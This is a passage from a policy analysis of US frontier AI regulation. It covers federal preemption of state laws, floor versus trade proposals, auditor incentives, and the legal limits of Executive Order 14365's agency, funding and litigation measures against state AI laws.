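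Trahan first met opposition from her own side. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reported that Massachusetts progressives pressed her over the freeze, and Carson's group ran advertisements against it in her state. The AFL-CIO and the American Civil Liberties Union also opposed preemption. More than 130 organizations signed a letter that told Congress, "Set a strong federal floor, and let the states build on it," according to the Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Joins Letter Calling on Congress to Reject the Great American Artificial* (2026). Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026) conceded the draft's transparency rules were worth having but said Congress could pass them on their own merits. The freeze had not won over the Republican leadership either. Majority Leader Steve Scalise favored preemption but looked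 to the Energy and Commerce Committee's chairman for a bill.

The sponsors narrowed the preemption clause over seven weeks of talks with outside groups, according to a press release carried by Capitol Releases. The July version would have barred states from placing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. It left much other state law alone but still covered most of what the frontier laws do. In November, Trahan's summary of a revised bill went much further, calling for "floor preemption", which would preempt weaker state laws but keep more protective ones in force.

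The election in between had changed Trahan's bargaining position. She writes that the requirements in the July bill "once felt like the best we could hope for in a Republican-controlled Congress" and are now "table stakes". She also cites months of feedback and new risks, including recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. But the objections to a freeze were the same in June as in November, and the biggest change was that she needed to concede less. The president still wants preemption and can veto her bill, so she may have to make some of the same concessions again.

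On 19 November, the day Trahan published her summary, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of their own bill, the SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) quotes Jacobs, a California Democrat, calling the bill "a floor – not a ceiling" that would let states adopt stronger protections for their communities. Maloy, a Utah Republican, said it "leaves room for Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own". Her reason is the more traditional conservative one, that a state should govern itself. Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, spoke about urgency and the need to get the bill right, and did not mention the states.

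### Who decides which law is more protective

If federal law sets a floor, somebody has to compare state law with it. Broadband Breakfast listed who would do this among the open questions for the next Congress, and neither Trahan nor the SAFE AI sponsors had released bill text when they announced their plans. Existing federal statutes handle the comparison in quite different ways.

| Federal law | What a state may do | Who decides whether the state rule qualifies |
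|---|---|---|
| Fair Labor Standards Act | Set a higher minimum wage | Usually nobody has to, because the higher number wins |
| Medical privacy rule under HIPAA | Keep privacy rules that are "more stringent" | Courts, using criteria written into the regulation |
| Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, on financial privacy | Give customers greater protection | The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, on its own initiative or on request |
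| Occupational Safety and Health Act | Run its own program if it is at least as effective | The Labor Department, which must approve the program first |

The Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank, recommends the Clean Air Act as a model, because it sets a national baseline and lets states adopt stronger protections. For factories and power plants that works much like the minimum wage: a state may set a tighter emission limit, and anyone can compare the two figures. (Cars follow a different rule.)

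Some AI rules, such as reporting deadlines and maximum penalties, are easy to compare, but others are not. Trahan's revised bill would make developers report near misses. New York requires developers to report stolen model weights only if somebody has died or been hurt, but they must do so within 72 hours. If the federal deadline were 15 days, New York's law would require faster reports of fewer incidents, and a judge could reasonably call either law more protective.

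Which law is stricter depends on whether the judge compares whole laws or single provisions. If the judge compares whole laws, a federal statute with audits and near-miss reports might count as stricter than New York's RAISE Act, and the whole act would be preempted, including its shorter reporting deadline. If the judge compares single provisions, that deadline would survive for the incidents New York covers, and the federal duty to report near misses would also apply. The HIPAA rule is close to the second method. It treats a state provision as more stringent if, for example, it restricts a disclosure that federal law would allow or gives patients greater access to their records. Congress could write a similar list for AI that includes, for example, shorter deadlines, more kinds of reportable incident and more frequent audits.

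Such a list would still leave hard cases. A state might require developers to publish their safeguards in more detail, which would help outside researchers but might also help attackers. Whoever decides those cases will have significant power over state law. If Congress gave the decision to the Commerce Department, an administration hostile to state regulation could find that hardly any state law was more protective. The workplace safety model is even riskier for states, because where a federal standard exists, a state's own rule on the same hazard generally has no force until the Labor Department approves the state's plan. Courts are slower, and a developer might wait years to learn which rule applied. But a state law would normally stay in force during the lawsuit unless a judge suspended it. People who want a floor because they do not trust a federal agency to act also have little reason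 to let that agency decide these cases.

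## The case for trading state rules for equal federal ones

A federal floor would leave developers subject to both federal and state rules. Some people would instead let Congress displace state law only on subjects where it imposes federal duties at least as strong. Under this approach, a bill requiring audits of frontier developers could displace Illinois's audit rule but not a state law on hiring software.

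### Who would accept a trade

Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, argued for this kind of trade in *AI Federalism* (2025), before the Great American AI Act appeared. He proposed that the scope of preemption should match the scope of federal policy, perhaps "close to 1:1". Under this approach, a federal law that protected AI whistleblowers and required transparency reports would displace state laws only on those two subjects.

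His evidence is the history of electric power regulation. Cities were the main regulators at first, and states began to take over in 1907. The Federal Power Act of 1935 then put a federal commission in charge of interstate wholesale sales and left retail sales to the states. Nobody could have drawn that line in the 1880s, when a power plant could serve only customers a few miles away. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), which studied how Congress handled earlier technologies, also concluded that legislators need not divide federal and state authority all at once.

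AI companies have adopted versions of the idea. Anthropic's June policy framework (2026) opposed any preemption without a rigorous federal regime. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) calls for "reverse federalism", in which states develop common rules and Congress then adopts them nationally. ARI opposed the June draft's freeze but would accept narrow preemption if government, not developers, set mandatory safety standards (*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*).

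Others would accept a broader trade. In *Be It Enacted*, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, proposed a federal framework that would preempt state law. In *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, the policy analyst Anton Leicht supported the general idea but wanted stronger federal duties in return for preemption.

| Proposal | What Congress would require | What states would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Bullock | Duties of Congress's choosing | Laws on the same subjects |
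| Anthropic | Risk testing, disclosure, outside evaluation and a way to block or deter unsafe releases | Only the frontier functions that Congress expressly takes over |
| OpenAI | Safety frameworks, yearly audits, incident reports and, later, federal testing before release | Laws on the same frontier safety risks |
| Ball | Transparency rules slightly stronger than the states' | Laws on algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure and mental health, for three years |
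| Leicht | At least light testing before release or minimal regulation of the companies themselves | Frontier laws and some other burdensome AI laws |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms sound alike but could produce different results. Suppose Congress regulated testing and reporting, and a state then required developers to carry insurance against catastrophic damage. The state law would survive under Anthropic's terms, because Congress had not regulated such insurance. OpenAI's terms would probably displace the state law, because it concerns the same risks as the federal one.

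The companies also disagree about how much power the federal government should have. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants an agency that has the power to block releases from the agency's first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). OpenAI's blueprint would let CAISI test a model and recommend changes but not stop its release.

### The federal capacity argument

Bullock's case for acting now starts from the possibility that AI will have extremely serious consequences for national security within ten years, and perhaps within two. He expects that governments would then need far more demanding rules than today's disclosure laws. He argues that the federal government would almost certainly have to write and enforce those rules, because it has much more expertise and money than any state and only it can realistically run complex national security programs.

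To build that kind of expertise, an agency has to hire specialists whom AI companies also want, set up secure ways to receive and share secrets, and learn which information matters. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) expects this to take years, so a government that waited until the dangerous systems existed would start too late. The United States has been slow to do this. Britain's AI Security Institute receives ten times as much funding as its American counterpart, according to Bullock (2026) in the newsletter AI Frontiers. When the administration restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 in June, it had to improvise with export-control powers not designed for AI models.

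Bullock thinks state laws cannot make up for this, mainly because states cannot write and update detailed technical standards. Elon Musk's xAI complied with SB 53 by publishing a safety framework that Bullock calls bare-bones, and California has no realistic way to demand a better one. The June draft would have let the Commerce Department set a minimum quality for these frameworks. New York's office can write rules, but Bullock doubts that a state financial regulator could supervise California software companies as rigorously as a federal department.

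Lehane (2026), OpenAI's global affairs chief, similarly says in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that states should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts with access to classified systems. OpenAI has an interest in facing fewer regulators, but the point about classified information is sound.

Libertarians object that a government with new powers will find reasons to use them. Bullock concedes that he cannot rule out abuse, but replies that rapid AI progress may cause a surge in public demand for regulation, and that companies might then prefer a government that could respond competently.

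The capacity argument is a good reason for federal legislation, but it doesn't require Congress to displace state law. Congress could fund CAISI and license auditors while California went on enforcing SB 53. Preemption would be a concession made to secure a deal. In November 2025, Bullock noted that Republicans would need seven Democratic senators to overcome a filibuster and would have to offer them some real federal policy. From January, Democrats will instead need Republican votes in the Senate.

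### How auditors compete for clients

Auditing is the clearest example of what a federal agency could add. Illinois requires audits that follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but frontier AI evaluation is too new to have many. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor.

Suppose two firms offer to audit the same developer. One would read the documents it received and finish in two weeks, while the other would interview engineers, check their answers against records and take three months. If both methods satisfy the law, the developer has good reason to hire the quicker firm, and the thorough one must relax its methods or lose business. The Illinois ban on tying payment to the result would not help, because the developer could still reward a lenient firm by hiring it again the next year. In the race to the bottom that Bullock predicts, only the uncertain prospect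 of a lawsuit after an accident would discourage companies from hiring rubber-stamp auditors.

A federal licensing agency could change this. An auditor that approved poor work would risk losing its license and, with it, all its clients. Minimum requirements would rule out the two-week audit. Under the June draft, CAISI would have to write such requirements, along with rules on auditors' conflicts of interest, funding disclosure and loss of licenses. The FRONTIER Act would give a new Commerce Department official 180 days to write licensing rules for the independent verification organizations that assess the very largest developers. Congress's audit office would report each year on whether those organizations were still independent of the AI industry, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*.

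Licensing reduces the conflict of interest but does not end it, because developers would still choose among the licensed firms. Anthropic's framework warns of "evaluator shopping" and suggests that the government could also rate evaluators on the rigor of their public reasoning and assign the best ones at random, at least in high-stakes cases. It also suggests that developers could pay into a common fund, so that no evaluator depended on one client.

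A field experiment in pollution auditing provides good evidence for reforms of this kind. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. Those auditors routinely reported emissions just under the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had others recheck their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. AI audits would be harder to recheck because they have no comparable physical measurement, but AI auditors have the same incentive to report favorably when the companies they audit choose and pay them.

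A federal audit can also be weaker than the state audit it replaces. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposes yearly audits under an industry-funded body with federal oversight. Auditors would see predefined sets of documents, and companies could respond to findings before the report became final. The report would stay confidential, whereas Illinois requires developers to publish a redacted copy. If a federal rule only had to cover the same subject as the state rule it replaced, Google's version would qualify.

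Better auditing doesn't depend on preemption either. Congress could create a licensed profession of auditors, and Illinois could accept their work under the equivalence clause already in the state's act.

### Why Bullock opposed the June draft

Bullock called the Great American AI Act the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good as written. He expected courts to apply its three-year bar on state regulation of AI model development well beyond frontier laws, for example to a Texas ban on developing AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material.

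*A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, a reply in the newsletter Out of Control, argues that Bullock overlooked the word "model". It reads the bar as covering the making of models but not the products that companies build with them, which would have left most state AI laws in force, including the Texas ban. Both sides agree that the bar would have blocked the three frontier laws.

Bullock cared more about laws that states had not yet written. He sees the current statutes as a foundation and expects more capable models to make stronger laws politically possible in 2027, 2028 and 2029. The draft would have blocked those laws. Because states have passed AI laws far more easily than Congress has, he feared that the country would be stuck with a 2026 framework indefinitely.

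He also found gaps in the federal duties. The draft protected employees who reported violations of federal law, as state law already did, but not those who reported serious dangers that broke no law. It also left unclear what would happen if an auditor found a developer's safeguards inadequate. Bullock thought both problems could be fixed and said that even flawed provisions were better than none, so his main objection was to the breadth of the preemption. If the draft had displaced only state rules on catastrophic-risk audits, transparency and incident reporting, he would have considered it "a very reasonable compromise". The FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, came close to those terms.

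### Frozen standards and expiry dates

Even if federal rules exactly matched the state rules they displaced, states could no longer strengthen them. If Congress required one audit a year and displaced state audit rules, no state could require audits every three months, however fast the models improved. A state could still try to ban unreasonably risky releases, which is a different subject from audits.

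The obvious remedy is to give the preemption clause an expiry date. When it lapses, states regain their power to regulate, and the federal duties, if they are permanent, become a minimum that states can exceed. Congress would then have to pass a law to keep preemption rather than to end it, which makes a large difference because Congress passes so few AI laws.

Ball's proposal and the June draft would both limit preemption to three years. In 2025, Bullock suggested two years instead, because he thought three might be too long given that the public had not yet seen ChatGPT three years earlier. But if an agency took 180 days to write its rules, a two-year limit would leave only about eighteen months of experience with them, or one or two rounds of yearly audits, before states could legislate again. The official summary of the FRONTIER Act mentions no expiry date.

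Temporary preemption can also become permanent. In 1998, Congress passed the Internet Tax Freedom Act, which banned certain state taxes for three years. It extended the ban several times and made it permanent in 2016. Developers who had spent three years under one national rule would lobby hard to keep it. Weinberg's *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug* rejects even a three-year ban, because independent legislatures working at the same time will think of rules that a single regulator would miss. Even if the ban expired on schedule, states would have lost the experiments they could have run during those years.

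### Federal duties that nobody carries out

Trading state rules for federal ones is a bad deal if the federal agency does not do its job. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, and Bullock noted in July that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had generally signaled skepticism about AI safety concerns. As of 22 June, the department still had not published the evaluation of "onerous" state AI laws that Executive Order 14365 required, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026).

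The details of a statute can make this problem worse. OpenAI's blueprint would eventually require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before release, but if CAISI missed its deadline for lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. The requirement would therefore weaken if Congress underfunded CAISI.

Bullock replies that even a neglected statute would give the government legal powers it could use once new dangers persuaded it to act. That is a reason to create federal duties, but it does not justify ending state duties before the federal ones work. ARI's terms deal with this problem better, because states would keep full authority until Congress had enacted and implemented a strong framework. For example, a bill could keep Illinois's audit rule in force until federally licensed auditors delivered their first reports. Developers who disliked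 the overlap would then have a reason to press the department to finish. This condition would not help if a later administration stopped enforcing the federal rules after the state laws lapsed.

### What industry would still face

A trade covering only the three frontier laws would do little for much of industry. It would spare large developers some paperwork, but businesses would still face state laws on hiring software, chatbots and pricing. Ball and Leicht wanted broader preemption partly for this reason.

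Leicht also thought that safety advocates and their opponents should settle before the 2026 midterms, while both still had influence, because public anger about jobs and children would soon push frontier safety off the agenda. That forecast looks wrong so far. After Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, the White House and members of both chambers took up frontier risk, and by November Trahan was asking for more than she had in June. But Leicht warned that a deal might never become law, and none has.

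A wider trade also takes protections from people who gain little in return. A job applicant wrongly rejected by hiring software, for example, could lose a state protection against algorithmic discrimination in exchange for better federal audits of frontier models. Bullock would avoid this by handling each subject separately, so that Congress would displace state law on hiring software, for instance, only after deciding how to regulate it. OpenAI's blueprint would similarly leave states free to legislate on youth protection, energy and AI education. A frontier developer can accept those terms more easily than a company that mainly sells or uses AI products, which would still face the state laws that trouble it.

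## Whether the president can displace state AI laws without Congress

Congress would have to pass a statute to create a federal ceiling, a floor or a trade. After Congress twice declined to block state AI laws in 2025, President Trump issued Executive Order 14365, which directs federal agencies to sue states over their AI laws, list the ones they consider worst, withhold broadband money and look for federal rules that could override state laws.

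### What the order tells agencies to do

An executive order directs the executive branch. It can require the Commerce Department to write a report, but it cannot repeal a California statute or excuse a company from obeying one. The White House's executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reflects this limit. It calls on the president's advisers to draft a bill that would preempt state laws and, in the meantime, directs agencies to use their existing powers to "check the most onerous and excessive laws."

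| Instrument | Legal theory | Deadline | What happened | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department's AI Litigation Task Force | State laws violate the Constitution or conflict with federal regulations | 10 January 2026 | The department created it on 9 January and joined a suit against Colorado in April | A court has to agree, and there are few federal AI rules for a state law to conflict with |
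| Commerce Department's list of "onerous" laws | None; the list guides other agencies | 11 March 2026 | Commerce had not published it by late June | The list has no legal force |
| Conditions on broadband money | Washington may attach conditions to grants | 11 March 2026 | A September notice left the AI condition for later | Congress did not write this condition |
| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) reporting standard | A federal standard would override conflicting state rules | 90 days after the Commerce list | The 90 days start only when Commerce publishes its list | No statute clearly gives the FCC power over AI developers |
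| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) policy statement | State laws that force companies to deceive customers conflict with federal law | 11 March 2026 | The FTC proposed a statement on 1 July | Companies can usually obey both laws by disclosing what they do |

Only the Justice Department met its deadline, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). The Commerce Department's delay matters most because its list of state laws is the first step in the sequence the order sets up, as Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* explains. Commerce was supposed to refer listed laws to the task force, and states with those laws would lose broadband money. The task force can sue without a referral, but the FCC has no deadline until Commerce publishes the list.

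The order requires the list to include, at a minimum, state laws that make AI models "alter their truthful outputs" and those that may force developers to disclose information in a way that violates the Constitution. The first category is aimed at Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, the only state law the order singles out. The second could include the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, which mostly require developers to publish and report information.

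Putting a state law on the list would not change what a developer has to do. A company would still have to report an incident to New York within 72 hours, and the state could still fine it for failing to do so. Publishing the list might even help the states, because a state that lost money over its listing would have something specific to challenge in court. While the list remains unpublished, a legislature considering a new AI bill can only guess whether the bill would cost the state money.

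### Why an agency needs power from Congress

Federal regulations can preempt state law, but only within the authority that Congress has given the agency. The leading case is *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986), which concerned how quickly phone companies write off equipment such as switches and cables. The companies recover the cost of this equipment from their customers, so the write-off schedule affects monthly bills. In the early 1980s, the FCC ordered states to use its faster schedule when they set local rates, arguing that slower state schedules would frustrate the competition it wanted to encourage. The Supreme Court rejected the order because Congress had left local rates to the states. The Court wrote that an agency "literally has no power to act" until Congress gives it that power, no matter how useful the agency thinks preemption would be.

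The dispute over net neutrality tested the same principle in a setting much closer to AI. Net neutrality rules stop internet providers from blocking or slowing lawful websites. In 2018, the FCC repealed the federal rules by reclassifying broadband as an "information service", a category it has little power to regulate. It also barred states from adopting their own rules. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the repeal but struck down the blanket bar on state rules. The court held that because the FCC had given up its power to impose such rules on providers, it needed some other grant of authority to forbid states from imposing them. One judge dissented on this point, arguing that states should not be able to undo a federal decision to deregulate.

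California had already passed a net neutrality law in 2018, and the Justice Department sued on the day the governor signed it. The state agreed not to enforce the law while the *Mozilla* case was pending. The department dropped its suit in 2021, after a change of administration, but industry groups continued theirs, arguing that the law conflicted with the federal policy of leaving broadband unregulated. In *ACA Connects v. Bonta* (2022), the federal appeals court for the western states refused to block the law, because the FCC could not preempt state rules on a subject it had no authority to regulate in that way.

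Despite these cases, a federal agency that prefers light regulation can sometimes preempt state law if Congress has put it in charge of the subject and it decides that a stricter rule would do harm. The administration's difficulty is that Congress has not put any agency in charge of frontier AI safety.

The president has slightly more power to displace state law in foreign affairs. In 2003, the Supreme Court struck down a California law that made insurers disclose policies they had sold in Europe before and during the Holocaust, because it interfered with presidential agreements with Germany and other countries. The case is an awkward precedent for states because it involved a disclosure law that no federal statute expressly displaced. But the Court relied on a long practice of presidents settling claims against foreign governments and companies. It refused to extend that reasoning in *Medellín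 v. Texas* (2008), holding that a president could not override Texas's criminal procedure with a memorandum about an international court's judgment. Displacing state AI laws because of a general concern about competition with China looks much more like the Texas case. The president's argument would be stronger if the United States made an agreement with another government about frontier models and a state law interfered with it.

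### The FCC's missing authority

The order directs the FCC to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. In theory, such a standard is the greatest threat to the state frontier AI laws because it could displace their reporting duties.

Under *Louisiana* and *Mozilla*, however, the FCC would first have to show that it can make AI developers report anything. Congress gave it authority over communication by wire and radio. A chatbot's developer is not a communications company just because people reach the chatbot through the internet, any more than a bank with a website is. In 2025, another federal appeals court held that the FCC could not impose net neutrality even on broadband providers, because they too offer an information service. The FCC would struggle to claim more power over AI developers than it has over broadband providers.

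The FCC had already raised state AI laws in a separate proceeding on wired networks. Congress lets the FCC preempt state rules that effectively prohibit telecommunications service, but that power is far better suited to a city that refuses permits for fiber cables than to a state that requires a safety plan. State attorneys general and EPIC filed objections in that proceeding in December 2025, according to *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026).

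### The FTC's deception theory

The FTC is in a better position because Congress has given it broad power to stop business deception. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive" practices and plainly covers AI companies. If a state required chatbots to tell customers that they were human, a company could not obey without deceiving people, so the federal ban would override the state law.

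The commission tried to extend this reasoning to laws against algorithmic discrimination. It voted 2 to 0 on 1 July to seek comment on a proposed policy statement, which it published as the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) sets out the argument:

1. AI companies have told customers, directly or by implication, that their systems try to give accurate answers and do what users ask.
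2. A company that secretly steers a system toward some other objective, such as correcting what it sees as historical injustice, therefore misleads its customers.
3. A wish to comply with state law is no defense.
4. A state law that requires such steering conflicts with Section 5, so Section 5 preempts it.

The FTC (2026) used Colorado as its main example, saying in a press release that the state's act "appears to coerce companies into altering the output of their AI models". Colorado had already repealed the original rules at the center of the complaint, Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*. The FTC argued that the replacement raised similar concerns because a developer might still be liable when a customer used its product to discriminate.

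The FTC concedes that a company can avoid deception by telling users, clearly and often, what its system is designed to do. This concession leaves a gap in the agency's theory. Suppose a developer, fearing liability in Colorado, adjusts a hiring model so that it does not rank applicants from certain neighborhoods lower. Under the FTC's theory, this deceives an employer who expects the most accurate ranking. But if the developer prominently tells the employer about the adjustment, it complies with Section 5 and can still comply with Colorado's law, so the two laws do not directly conflict.

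The FTC could fall back on the looser kind of conflict preemption and argue that Colorado's law obstructs the purpose of Section 5. Arnold & Porter suggests the law might do this by pressuring developers to alter outputs in ways that are hard to disclose fully. This argument is weaker because the purpose of Section 5 is to prevent deception, and Colorado does not want anyone deceived. States have also had their own, often stricter, consumer protection laws alongside the federal one for decades.

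A policy statement is a weak basis for preemption in any case, because it explains how an agency reads a statute but, unlike a regulation, doesn't bind courts or states. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court gave no weight to a preamble in which the Food and Drug Administration claimed preemption of state lawsuits over drug labels. In the 1980s, the FTC tried to declare certain state restrictions on optometrists unfair practices, but the federal appeals court in Washington ruled in 1990 that Congress had not authorized it to treat a state's own laws that way. The current theory would preempt state laws indirectly, by targeting companies, but a court would probably want similarly clear evidence that Congress meant to allow it.

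The digital rights group EFF (2026) argued that the proposal exceeded the FTC's authority and violated the First Amendment by making a federal agency the judge of which AI answers are accurate enough. EPIC argued that obeying a consumer protection law cannot be a deceptive practice and that the FTC was trying to frighten companies out of complying. TechFreedom (2026), a technology policy group, had warned in March, before the proposal appeared, that none of the FTC's AI cases seemed to have produced a decision on the merits. Unlike earlier policy statements on deception, which summarized years of settled law, the proposal had none to summarize.

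The statement was still a proposal on 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast. Even a final version would have little to do with frontier safety, because SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 do not tell a developer what its model should answer. They make the developer publish its safety plan and punish it for materially false statements about whether it follows the plan, which is close to how Section 5 already treats deception. A company that advertised safeguards it had secretly dropped could face both a state penalty and an FTC deception case.

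A determined FTC might call a safeguard a distortion, such as when a model refuses a biologist's question because the answer could help someone make a weapon. The developer would again respond by disclosing the safeguard, and the frontier laws already require developers to disclose how they limit such risks. These laws also let developers choose their own safeguards, so the FTC could not easily show that the state had forced the refusal.

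### Conditions on broadband money

The federal government can often pay states to do things it could not order them to do. The order uses this approach with the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), which Congress created in 2021 with $42.45 billion to bring internet service to places without it. The administration rewrote the program's rules in 2025 to favor cheaper projects, leaving about $21 billion unspent. The order would make states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for non-deployment funds, the money left after states have paid for their networks. Under the program's original rules, states could spend this money on telehealth, cybersecurity, job training and similar purposes, according to StateScoop's *NTIA shares long-awaited update on use of leftover BEAD funds*.

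The Supreme Court set the basic limits on grant conditions in *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987). Congress had told states that they would lose 5 percent of certain highway grants if they let people under 21 buy alcohol. The Court upheld the condition because Congress had stated it clearly, so states knew what they were agreeing to. The condition was also related to the purpose of the grants, since some young people drink and drive. It did not require states to violate anyone's constitutional rights, and the sum was small enough that states still had a real choice.

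In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), the Supreme Court found that Congress had gone too far. The Affordable Care Act required states to expand Medicaid, the health program for people with low incomes, or risk losing all their existing Medicaid money, which made up more than a tenth of the average state's budget. The Court called this threat "a gun to the head" and held that Congress could withhold only the new funds from states that refused. It also objected to surprising states with new conditions after they had joined a program.

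Coercion would be a weak argument for California. Its entire BEAD allocation was about $1.9 billion, well under 1 percent of the state's annual spending, and only part of the allocation is at stake. One stronger objection is that the president wrote this condition, whereas Congress wrote the ones in *Dole* and *NFIB*. The BEAD statute sets out how states must choose projects and spend the money, and it has no condition about AI regulation. In 2018, the federal appeals court for the western states ruled against President Trump on this ground when he tried to withhold grants from cities that limited cooperation with immigration officers. The administration can point out that the BEAD statute gives officials some discretion over additional uses of the money, but the power to approve another use does not obviously include the power to disqualify a state because of an unrelated law.

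States also joined the program years before the order, so they had no warning that an AI law could cost them money. The condition must also relate to the purpose of the grant, and it is hard to see how a safety plan at OpenAI would affect broadband construction in rural Illinois. To address this objection, the order requires the government's notice to explain how fragmented AI regulation threatens broadband projects and the AI applications that depend on fast networks.

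Congress had a chance to supply the missing authority. A Senate committee's version of the 2025 moratorium offered states $500 million in new broadband funds if they stopped regulating AI for ten years. Senator Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, warned that the wording could put the whole $42.45 billion at risk. *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*, from her office, notes that Senator Cruz read the condition more narrowly. The Senate then removed the moratorium almost unanimously. A president who imposes a similar condition six months later cannot easily argue that Congress silently approved it.

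The administration has been slow to carry out the threat. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told senators in February that states would be able to keep the leftover money, according to Stateside's *Broadband Funding Advances, Digital Equity Returns*. In March, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which runs BEAD within the Commerce Department, postponed its guidance on spending the money and which states might be ineligible. Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026) gives the agency's explanation. NTIA's head, Arielle Roth, told a House hearing on 30 June to expect the guidance "this summer", according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026).

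On 3 September, NTIA released part of the money. States could use some of it for another round of construction in places the first round had missed. Broadband Breakfast's *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round* (2026) noted that the agency still had to say which states were ineligible because of their AI laws. One research group's early estimate put the new round at $5.6 billion to $9.3 billion, leaving roughly $12 billion to $15 billion for other uses.

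Both Republican and Democratic states want that money. On 30 September, Keith (2026) reported in *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* that six senators, including the Republicans Susan Collins of Maine and Bill Cassidy of Louisiana, were pressing for the remaining guidance. A long list of onerous laws would therefore anger some of the president's own party, while a short one would leave most state AI laws alone.

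The order also directs every agency to consider similar conditions on its discretionary grants. A state might have to promise not to enforce a listed law while it received the money. Conditions on future grants would be easier to defend than the BEAD condition because they would give states fair notice, but agencies would still need authority from Congress to impose them.

### The Colorado case

A constitutional challenge does not require a federal AI law, because the Constitution itself overrides state law. The Justice Department made such a challenge in its case against Colorado.

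Colorado's 2024 act covered AI systems that played a substantial part in important decisions about jobs, housing, loans and education. It required developers and the businesses using their systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which included unintentionally producing worse results for a protected group. Developers had to disclose how they had trained their systems and what discrimination might result. Businesses had to assess the systems' effects and tell people when AI was involved in a decision about them. The legislature postponed the law once, to 30 June 2026, after failing to agree on amendments.

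xAI sued on 9 April. As Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026), in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, explain, it argued that the act compelled speech, burdened interstate commerce, was too vague and violated the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. None of these claims depended on preemption by a federal statute.

The Justice Department asked to join the case on 24 April and argued only that the act violated equal protection. It said the state was requiring discrimination, because a developer that must avoid unequal results would have to treat people differently by race or sex. It also said the state was permitting discrimination by exempting systems used solely to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. In its announcement, the Justice Department (2026) called such laws an attempt to force "woke DEI ideology" on AI companies.

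Arguing equal protection let the Justice Department join xAI's existing lawsuit without having to show that Colorado had interfered with any federal AI policy. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 allows the attorney general to join a private lawsuit over the denial of equal protection based on race, sex or religion if the case is of general public importance.

Colorado put up little resistance. Its attorney general, Phil Weiser, agreed not to enforce the act against xAI until the court had ruled on the company's request to block it, and xAI agreed not to make that request until Weiser had finished writing rules under the act. On 14 May, five weeks after xAI sued, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mainly on giving people notice, according to Broadband Breakfast, so the court never had to decide.

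The lawsuit probably helped push the legislature to act, but the legislature had plenty of other reasons. Polis and Weiser had both criticized the original act, lawmakers had been trying to amend it since 2024, and it was about to take effect. The case therefore shows that federal pressure can help end a law that the state's own leaders dislike, but it is little guide to how a court would rule on a law that a state wanted to defend.

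The equal protection theory is almost useless against the frontier laws. These laws classify companies by computing power and revenue, and do not require anyone to equalize results between racial groups or between men and women. Courts normally uphold economic distinctions if the legislature had any rational reason for them, and a state can easily explain why it regulates the largest developers first. To attack SB 53, the department would have to argue that the law burdens interstate commerce or compels speech. Like the equal protection argument, those arguments do not depend on a federal statute.

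There is little sign that the administration has challenged state frontier AI safety laws in court. Broadband Breakfast reviewed the administration's year of preemption efforts in late November and described federal litigation only against Colorado, with no mention of a federal suit against California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act or Illinois's SB 315. It also listed as an open question whether the task force would obtain any court ruling before Congress passed a statute.

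### Pressure without a ruling

The administration has come closer to stopping a frontier law in Utah, without going to court. House Bill 286 would have required frontier developers to publish safety and child protection plans and would have protected whistleblowers. Its sponsor, Republican Doug Fiefia, later signed the state legislators' letter against the Great American AI Act. In a letter on 12 February 2026, the White House called the bill "unfixable". The bill later died in the legislature.

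The letter had no legal force, so Utah could still have passed the bill. The White House opposed the bill even though, under Executive Order 14365, the president's advisers may not recommend preempting child safety laws. That exception covers only their proposals to Congress, so it did not protect Fiefia from political pressure.

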